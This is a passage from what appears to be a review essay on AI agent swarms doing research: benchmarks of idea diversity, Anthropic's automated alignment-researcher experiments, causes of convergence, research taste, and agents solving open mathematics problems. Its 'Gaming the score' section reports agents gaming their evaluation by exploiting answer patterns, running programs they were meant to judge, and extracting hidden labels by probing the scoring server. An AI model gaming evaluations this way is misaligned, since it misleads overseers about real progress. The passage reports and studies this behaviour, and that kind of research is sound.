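The last two measures are weaker. The keyword measure uses the most frequent keywords, which are the popular topics, so a pool that explored neglected questions would score badly. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest and oldest model, came closest to the human papers on this measure, with 36.3% against 39.1%, so a high score can't be strong evidence of good ideas. Tang and Yang tested their citation method on human papers and found a correlation of only 0.155 between a paper's own score and its neighbours' score. The overall deficit in citation score was 21%, but only 13% to 16% for each agent design taken separately.

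The most relevant result for a swarm looking for research problems is that only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. A language model did the labelling, and Tang and Yang give no equivalent figure for human papers. Most human papers probably take over an existing question too, so 10.5% may not be low by human standards. Still, agents given a topic and told to be original seem mostly to look for new methods for existing questions.

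Four of the five models had 8 to 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. The fifth was GPT-5.4, which accounted for only about 1% of the runs, judging from the totals and assuming that the other four ran on every set of starting papers. GPT-5.4 had the best citation score of the five, matching the human papers. But its ideas were the narrowest relative to human papers, with an average distance of 0.518 against 0.585 for the human papers.

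### Pools without starting papers

The benchmark *IdeaTaste* avoids the anchoring problem. In its simplest setting, agents received only a description of a research area, such as code generation, and searched the literature up to the end of 2025 themselves. A language model then split each proposal into parts, such as its problem, motivation and approach, and checked whether the most similar proposals in the pool shared them. Comparing the most similar proposals catches repetition that an average distance can hide.

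The gap on this measure was much larger. Human papers from 2026 scored between 84% and 88% for diversity, where 100% would mean that no idea shared any part with its neighbours. Pools of 300 proposals scored between 13% and 19% when they came from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and between 38% and 66% when they came from the 375-billion-parameter K2 Horizon. The human pools were larger, with 1,136 to 5,188 papers, and overlap is harder to avoid in a larger pool, so a comparison at equal size would probably favour the human papers even more.

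Assigning each agent a topic made the pools far more varied, and K2 Horizon then came within two points of the human papers in some areas. But the added variety did not bring the proposals much closer to what researchers went on to do. Across more than 90,000 proposals, machine pools matched the ideas in 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. Agents often found the same problems as human researchers but rarely the same approaches. As the pools grew from 300 proposals to equal the number of human papers, up to 17 times more, the match improved slowly and then levelled off.

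As with *HindSight*, a poor match may reflect a good idea that researchers overlooked. Researchers can also read one another's work during the year, which makes their papers more alike. The blind reviews in *IdeaTaste* help test whether the unmatched proposals were missed opportunities. On a 100-point scale for expected success, proposals with a human counterpart scored 15 points below the papers, and those without one scored 26 points below. The unmatched proposals therefore looked weaker, though reviewers in 2026 may already have known that some of the matched approaches worked.

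Matching human work is also a poor measure of quality by itself. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from reviewers. Vague proposals may match human ideas more easily.

### The same few kinds of idea

If machine ideas share problems with human papers but not approaches, sorting them by kind instead of subject may show what they have in common. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) did this in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They started with 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they used a language model to identify four to eight earlier studies that probably led to its main idea. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked each model to propose its own idea.

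Another model sorted every idea, human and machine, by the gap it was meant to fill and the type of method it used, with seven categories for each. Connecting separate lines of research was the motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and for 47.1% to 64.2% of the machine ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main contribution of 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the machine ideas. Mixing ideas from the nine models would not remove this bias, because the percentages for any mixture would stay within those ranges.

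Chen and colleagues measure how evenly ideas are spread over seven categories with normalised entropy, H, which is 1 when all the categories are equally common and 0 when every idea falls into one. A value of H is equivalent to 7^H equally common categories. For the gaps that the ideas address, H is 0.926 for the human ideas (6.1 categories) and ranges from 0.550 to 0.758 across the models (2.9 to 4.4 categories).

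The wording of the ideas follows the same pattern. Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence and looked at the main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models and 2.35% of the human ideas. Human researchers more often replaced one component of an existing method (9.13%, against 0.92% for the models) or separated two things that earlier work had treated as one.

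The task itself may encourage models to connect papers, since it gives them several papers and asks for gaps across them. Chen and colleagues found the same preference when they tried other wordings, and supplying summaries of the full papers moved the mix of ideas slightly further from the human one. But every version still gave the model a handful of papers together. The human authors never worked from such a list, which Chen and colleagues reconstructed from the finished paper. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, although the prompt alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

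### What scientists thought of ideas drawn from their own papers

All these comparisons rely heavily on language models to sort or match ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked human experts instead. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to extract each paper's central puzzle, its background and the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. The researchers asked each paper's authors to rate five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

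Bao and colleagues compared breadth by measuring how similar the hypotheses for the same paper were. Hypotheses from the 19 ordinary chat models were more alike than those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Part of the evidence comes from compressing the embeddings into two or three dimensions, which distorts large distances, but similarities in the original embeddings show the same pattern. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether reasoning models' hypotheses are more or less varied than those of human scientists.

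This finding appears to conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, who found that switching on extended reasoning in two models narrowed the mix of ideas. The share of ideas about connecting separate lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both results could be right, because embeddings respond strongly to subject matter, and a model could cover many subjects while making the same kind of proposal about each. The studies also made different comparisons. Bao and colleagues compared two groups of models that differ in size and training as well as reasoning. Chen and colleagues changed only the reasoning, which is a cleaner test, but they tested just two models.

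Bao and colleagues also looked for null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Human authors seldom propose these, and every model proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues write in the abstract that no model proposes them spontaneously, but their results establish only a lower rate. They attribute this to the training data, which contains few negative results because scientists rarely publish them. A swarm with this tendency would propose many new effects to look for but would seldom question whether an accepted effect is real. However, the researchers didn't ask the models for null hypotheses, and a direct request might be enough to get them.

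Letting scientists choose among machine ideas may narrow the pool further. Authors rated ideas similar to their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and they were more willing to adopt them. Of these three qualities, an idea's probability of being true influenced adoption more than twice as much as novelty did. This preference is sensible for someone with a laboratory to fund, but it means that scientists are least likely to adopt the most unusual ideas.

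AI judges are not yet a reliable alternative. When three AI systems rated the hypotheses on the scale the authors had used, no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any quality. The judges gave nearly everything a middling to good score, so their ratings were almost useless for choosing between two ideas. They did better when they compared two ideas directly, choosing the author's preferred idea 53% to 61% of the time, but rewording the question could change their answers.

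Bao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings. It made the right choice 62% to 69% of the time in biology and 62% to 67% in social science. They found that two reviewers at the same academic conference agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. Training therefore helps with screening, as Wen and colleagues also found, but the advantage over direct comparison is only a few percentage points on most qualities. A model trained on scientists' preferences presumably also favours ideas close to what they already do.

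All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, and some are very small, so these ratings are better evidence about how scientists choose than about what current models can propose.

### Evidence that agents can range more widely

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 from human teams and found that the AI teams were more creative by a wide margin. The six tasks included reducing plastic waste, keeping employees from leaving, and coping with an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry". A language model rewrote all the ideas in one plain style. Five human judges then scored them for novelty and usefulness without knowing the source.

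Hu and colleagues defined creativity as novelty multiplied by usefulness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference came from novelty (0.532 against 0.309), since the two groups' ideas were about equally useful. The best AI idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, though the AI teams had 13 times as many chances at a high score.

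This result bears on breadth only indirectly. The judges scored ideas one by one, but they had to rate originality relative to the other solutions, most of which came from AI teams. If those teams had kept repeating themselves, their originality scores should have been lower. This is evidence against severe repetition, at least on these tasks, but it is limited because each judge had to keep more than 800 ideas per task in mind.

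The human baseline was also fairly weak. The participants were mostly students and job-seekers recruited through university mailing lists, not specialists working on their own subject, and each team had up to 12 minutes per task. Teamwork among the AI agents explains little of the result, since single agents scored between 0.253 and 0.306. The best form of discussion improved on the single agent for all three models that Hu and colleagues tested both alone and in teams, but teams of six did no better than teams of three.

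Discussion helped teams of GPT-4.1 agents far more than teams using o3, a reasoning model. The GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.212 when they generated and ranked ideas without discussion, and 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed alternatives and voted on them. The same change raised o3's score from 0.322 to 0.343. Among both humans and agents, conversations that moved across many themes produced more creative ideas than those that stayed on one. How narrow a swarm's ideas are may therefore depend on how its agents interact as well as on the model.

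Another approach is to change what the agents read. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) presents a method for sampling research directions that make sense but that researchers would be unlikely to think of. Only ten people rated the ideas, each scoring one idea from each of four methods. With about one rating per idea, the scores provide little evidence about how the methods compare.

In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looks for solutions in distant fields. One agent reads work close to the problem and identifies a limitation that existing methods share. A second searches other fields for a mechanism that has overcome a similar difficulty, and a third writes the proposal. For example, web search engines save time by quickly fetching a rough list of candidates before ranking them carefully, and the same two steps can speed up a product recommendation system.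 The agents search a database of 2.77 million ideas that a language model extracted from papers.

When Liu and colleagues let the second agent search papers outside the problem's own field, its proposals' score for novelty relative to that field rose from 36.3% to 67.0%. Their novelty relative to all literature rose by only 5.3 percentage points. The difference makes sense, because a mechanism borrowed from another field is already known there, even if it is new to the field that borrows it. Such transfers can be very valuable, and a human researcher who knows one field well would miss many of them.

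The scores came from Qwen3.6-27B, the same model that the main version of the system runs on. Liu and colleagues compared its quality ratings with those of two human experts on 50 proposals, and the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. They did not check the scores for novelty relative to particular bodies of literature, where the large gain appeared.

*IdeaScientist* also systematically connects separate lines of research, an approach that Chen and colleagues found models overuse. It draws its material from more places, but nearly all its ideas may well be of the same kind. Liu and colleagues supplied the problem each time and scored every proposal separately. They did not test whether a thousand runs would produce a thousand different mechanisms or keep repeating the same twenty.

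## Anthropic's automated researchers and the choice of starting directions

A narrow pool of ideas matters only if it leads to worse results, and comparing proposals on paper can't show whether it does. Two experiments at Anthropic provide better evidence. In both, teams of agents proposed ways to make AI models safer, tested them, saw a score and tried again. A team did much better when each agent started from a different direction in the April 2026 experiment, but different starting points made no difference in the August 2026 one.

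### A strong model with a weak teacher

The April experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, concerned the known open problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. A small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, labelled a set of examples and made many mistakes. A model with about eight times as many parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, then had to learn the task without seeing any correct labels. The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is

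PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 65% with the teacher's labels has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and could post findings to a shared forum and exchange code with the others. A separate server held the correct answers, scored the agents' predictions and returned only the PGR. Within five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

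Some of the methods were fairly simple. One, with a PGR of 0.75, trained the student on only half of the examples, chosen partly for having the same weak label as examples that the strong model represented similarly. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, used the strong model's answers to several differently worded prompts to estimate which weak labels were wrong.

The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had several times as many working hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test. The result shows what a large, cheap search can achieve on this problem, but it is weak evidence of how an hour of an agent's work compares with an hour of a researcher's.

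### Nine agents with and without directions

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point. For example, one was to use tools that examine a model's internal workings, and another was to consider giving some training examples more weight than others. They also ran a second team of nine without any directions. This team improved more slowly and finished lower, although its score was still almost triple the human baseline, or a little under 0.7, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

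To measure how varied the ideas were, Claude sorted them into eleven families of methods. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the agents' current ideas, the measure that Chen, Zhao and Cohan used to compare human and machine ideas, but in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. In these units, H is equivalent to 2^H equally common families, and the maximum for nine agents is about 3.2 bits. The agents without directions quickly concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with directions stayed spread out.

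This comparison used only one team of each kind, so some of the difference in scores could be luck. Human researchers supplied the list of directions, so the variety came from them.

More detailed guidance seemed to do harm. In earlier development runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas, and the agents that worked from this pool made much less progress. Too many of the ideas involved self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. As in the Stanford execution study, many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and the agents wasted computing time on them. Vague directions still start the agents in different places, but each agent can change course after a bad result.

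### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, where the student had to judge whether an answer was correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

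Legitimate methods can still overfit one dataset, so the researchers tested two of the best on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop them. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on coding.

One of the agents' methods was less successful when tested on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. Nobody seems to have tried the method with a PGR of 0.97 at that scale. The researchers suspect that they poorly extracted the larger model's own judgements, which the tested method needs. A single test of one method is weak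 evidence either way.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues assume that alignment research already has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them, which fits the view that ideas are not scarce. They also suggest that a large volume of varied experiments may make up for poor research taste, and that the bottleneck is moving to designing good tests. Their results support this where tests are quick. Each training run took less than two hours, so a bad idea wasted little time. A field in which each test took a year could not replace judgement with volume.

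### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix each failure in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short description of a method and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The search ended after 48 hours, or earlier if progress stopped.

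For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall, so agents can't do well by exploiting a single test.

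The researchers also tried single-benchmark scoring, and it worked badly. A team that optimised one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads) closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one similar benchmark and −11.9% on another, where it made the model worse. With several benchmarks, the results transferred much better than in April. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected for further testing also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

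To compare these methods with human ideas, the group collected 30 proposals from 28 researchers, covering seven of the failures. All the researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the group implemented each proposal. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the safety score without reducing the model's general abilities.

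The people who proposed ideas never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human idea. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat the human and agent results as directly comparable.

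The researchers also began 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and let the agents revise them. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point, which suggests that the human ideas were no worse as places to start. Repeated testing and selection therefore probably account for much of the agents' advantage, although the agents were free to abandon the human idea during a run.

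The group also tested agents on a task closer to Anthropic's own needs. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, they closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The group measured this with a simulated audit in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour.

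This approach requires a failure that researchers can already measure, and new or very rare failures have no benchmark. The group also did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, but the group's check on general abilities was rough and would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 points. Another version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

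### Five human ideas instead of one

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested starting directions most carefully on jailbreaks. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents received the same human idea, and seven in which each agent received a different one. All three groups ended with similar scores, with the teams given no human idea slightly ahead.

Starting from different ideas made the search more varied at first. Its entropy was 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally common families of methods, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for teams that shared one idea. But this advantage vanished within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

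Directions may have helped in April but not in August for several reasons. The August agents received specific ideas, which had also worked badly in the April group's development runs. They could all read the same literature survey and a leaderboard of results, and published work may already have pointed to a good approach. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The April result could also be partly luck. The August comparison had seven teams of each kind, so it is more reliable evidence about specific ideas, but it did not test vague directions.

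Across the ten failures, the variety of a team's ideas did not correlate with its performance. The teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search, and the researchers conclude that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But any search that keeps its best result makes most of its gains early. If methods were random draws from a normal distribution, the best of the first 37 would on average be 80% as far above the mean as the best of 150. So the early gains are weak evidence that variety caused them.

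Forcing agents to be more original had mixed results. In two extra runs, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking, a model rejected any proposal it considered too predictable. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the earlier winners. In the simulated audits, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the earlier one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

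### Why agents converge

*SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) attributes convergence largely to how people set up the agents. An agent that works for hours builds up a long record of small improvements to one approach, which makes it less likely to try a completely different one. Most systems also keep only the best version of a program, so they discard a promising alternative if it currently scores lower. When agents share their results, they tend to abandon their own approaches and improve the leader's.

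SwarmResearch tries to prevent this by limiting what each agent sees. A lead agent reads summaries of all the work and decides where new agents should start. Some begin with an empty memory, while others inherit the history of the agent whose work they continue. Each works on a separate copy of the program, so weaker alternatives survive. Virk and colleagues told the lead agent not to prescribe specific ideas, because doing so could narrow the search to its habitual ideas.

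With a budget of $50 per task, SwarmResearch matched or beat two earlier systems on 13 of 15 optimisation tasks, counting some very small differences as ties. It changed 3.2 times as many lines of code per attempt as one of them, CORAL, whose agents share a memory. Virk and colleagues ran each system only once per task, so some of these wins may be luck.

They also tested how to divide 60 attempts between parallel agents and successive rounds. Of five fixed arrangements, the best usually had more agents than rounds, but the widest, with 30 agents and two rounds, was not the best on any of the five tasks. A lead agent that could change the balance during the search beat the best fixed arrangement on four of the five tasks. So even when a score is available, parallel agents need some successive rounds to be useful.

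The extra variety helped in a longer test on speeding up a language model. The largest gain came from the 23rd agent to finish, which started from a fresh copy and tried processing several pieces of text together. The final program was 4.58 times as fast as ordinary generation, compared with 2.26 times for CORAL, though its accuracy on test questions fell from 65.8% to 60.6%. Processing text in batches was already standard in existing software. The ideas that Virk and colleagues could not find in earlier work performed poorly, and one that had seemed successful turned out to have no real support when they repeated the test.

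Agents may also converge because the alternatives score worse. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents training a language model. They looked at only 43 of 447 available datasets, and one dataset supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. At hour 36, one agent noticed that the whole team depended on this dataset and trained a new model on other data. The new model lowered the team's score on logic, so the agent dropped it. Dropping it was sensible if the other data were worse. But the new approach was also competing with one the team had refined for a day and a half, and it might have needed similar effort to catch up.

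*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also attributes convergence mainly to how agents influence one another, and less to the model itself. Keeping agents apart is unlikely to solve the problem fully, because separate runs of the same model also produce narrow pools of ideas when there is no score to optimize. It may also worsen results. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the shared forum in one run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, but there was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance.

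### When similar ideas do harm

The largest study of whether variety improves results is Meta's *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 11,000 agent runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine learning competitions. The researchers counted the types of model that the agent planned to train in its first five ideas in each run. Agents running on the three stronger language models planned 3.5 types on average, and those on the three weaker ones planned 2.8. This correlation is weak evidence that variety improves results, because a better language model could produce both more varied ideas and better results.

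They therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions. They took two agent designs, removed the instructions that encouraged variety and asked the agents for similar ideas instead. The share of attempts that earned a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one design and 8.4 for the other.

About half of this drop came from two competitions that involved converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same model, T5, and running out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other approaches that worked. In these cases, variety made up for the agents' weakness at implementing ideas, so this benefit should shrink as agents become better programmers. The rest of the drop could be because agents with less varied ideas searched the possible solutions less well, though the new instructions may have affected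 them in other ways. The experiment only reduced variety below its usual level, so it can't show whether increasing it above that level would help.

### Choosing the next experiment

If agents can choose good experiments, they need fewer attempts and may depend less on variety. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. On eight machine learning tasks, a person or a model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

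Experimental taste here means efficiency. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

This is strong evidence that a model can be better than experienced people at one kind of research judgement. It is consistent with the poor results from judging ideas on paper, because a researcher in *TasteVal* sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next and can recover from a bad guess.

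The advantage may depend on having a clear score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and told it only that somebody would score its work. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never worked under the same conditions, so they might have slowed down just as much.

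The experts were still better at recognising chance results. The strongest of them measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 of the AI submissions with published work. None of these, and none of the human submissions, had a main component that was new to the literature, so the lack of novelty may be due more to the tasks than to the models. Most submissions from the more efficient runs combined known methods, as did 72% of the human ones.

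In all these experiments, people had already decided which problem was worth solving, and a program could score an attempt within hours. Even when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the model knew its task. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave models less help. Six models, working alone and in small teams, received seven recent papers on language technology and had to propose five small experiments for each paper. They ranked their proposals before seeing any results, and other agents then tried to carry out all 415 proposals.

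Three AI judges rated the results. An agent's first choice was the experiment the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, so the ranking added little or nothing. The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. For one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same check first, both alone and in teams. Kanke did not have human researchers do the same task, so it is unclear whether people would have chosen better.

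## AI agents on open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has thousands of precisely stated open problems, and a computer can check a finished proof. Agents can therefore work on very hard problems for as long as someone pays for the computing, without waiting for a laboratory or reviewers. In 2025, most of their successes came from trying many problems briefly. By the end of 2026, they had also solved some of the field's most famous problems, and mathematicians had started to worry about running out of good ones.

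### Sweeps over many problems

One of the first large sweeps of mathematical problems used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program and a scorer keeps the best versions. In 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 problems, many of which involve finding the best possible object of some kind. One example is finding the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size. The program proposes arrangements, and the score is the number of balls. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known answer to 23 of the problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. Some of the answers it matched may already be the best possible.

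The Erdős problems are a harder test, because most of them need a proof. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand questions, and hundreds were still open when people began running AI models on the whole list. In early 2026 Tao estimated the success rate at one or two percent per problem. A sweep of 600 problems at that rate gives 6 to 12 solutions. That is enough for regular announcements, and anyone who hears only about the solutions will overestimate how often the models succeed.

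In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Terence Tao*, that AI had made producing ideas almost effortless, and that the bottleneck was now verifying ideas and judging which ones advance a subject. He thought AI's strength was breadth, because a model can try every standard technique on a thousand problems, while people's strength was depth, because a person can stay with one problem for years and build on each failure. He therefore wanted mathematicians to pose large classes of problems for AI to work through, instead of concentrating on a few famous ones.

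OpenAI ran such a sweep seven months later. It gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and released 722 papers on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the problems, or 9.3%. OpenAI describes 63% of these as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted, and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, where a single object is enough to refute a claim. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

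Most of the successes took only one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much, the cost per success was about eleven times higher, which is still low compared with a mathematician's salary.

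The two success rates aren't directly comparable because the lists of problems differ. But the October sweep supports Tao's view of breadth, because a model that fails nine times in ten can still produce hundreds of results if it tries enough problems. His view of depth is less well supported, because by then two concentrated runs had gone well beyond a quick try at each problem.

### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

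The first of these runs concerned the Riemann zeta function. Its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, which places them on a line in the complex plane called the critical line.

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no training in mathematics told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and let it make all the mathematical decisions. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that more than 66% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of about 42%, set in 2020.

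*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) summarises the published account of the proof. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty subagents (agents that another agent starts) and wrote about 31 million tokens. Human mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, and reviewers looked for gaps. The proof also passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. An independent proof later reached the same bounds by a different method.

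This was a small swarm. It wrote about half a million tokens per subagent, and its total was only about 1.5 times the upper estimate for an average result in the October sweep. It tried many approaches to a single problem, but the figure of 600 may overstate its breadth, since an older model on a different task produced only 138 distinct ideas in 500 attempts.

Claude also switched from a problem it could not solve to one it could, the proportion of zeros on the line, which nobody had asked it about. Making such a switch is a useful part of research judgement, although this problem was long-standing and already had a published record to beat.

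### Ten thousand agents on the flow of fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. For a long time nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth external force drives the fluid. The proof did not cover the case without an external force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand agents running an internal model produced the proof in 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 4,200 times as many as Claude had used in August. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. An outside estimate puts the price to an ordinary customer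 at several million to about ten million dollars.

These figures come to about 13 million tokens per agent, or 41 per second over the whole 88 hours. That is a plausible speed for a large model writing without a break, so the agents were probably busy for most of the run. If Ord's λ of 0.5 to 0.7 holds for a swarm this large, the run achieved about as much as one agent would in one to six years.

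The same number of tokens could instead cover at least 6,500 attempts like those in October, more than one for every problem on OpenAI's list. The figures describe a single run, so we can't tell from them whether a thousand agents would have been enough.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a promising approach to problems of this type, a way to construct blowup in fluids under a rough force. Tao (2026) describes their method as building a solution in stages, each of which adds a small, localised, rapidly varying correction to the flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify the correction exponentially, while the fast parts barely affect the slow ones. The correction takes over just before the blowup, and the next stage can then begin.

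Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, spent about a year extending this approach from rough forces to smooth ones. They worked in a private capacity, with help from Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, appeared the day before OpenAI's announcement.

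Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Both statements could be true, since the company could have heard of the progress without anyone reading the prompts. If Buckmaster is right, one of the most valuable inputs to the run was the knowledge that experts were close to solving this kind of problem, which the agents did not find by searching.

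### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

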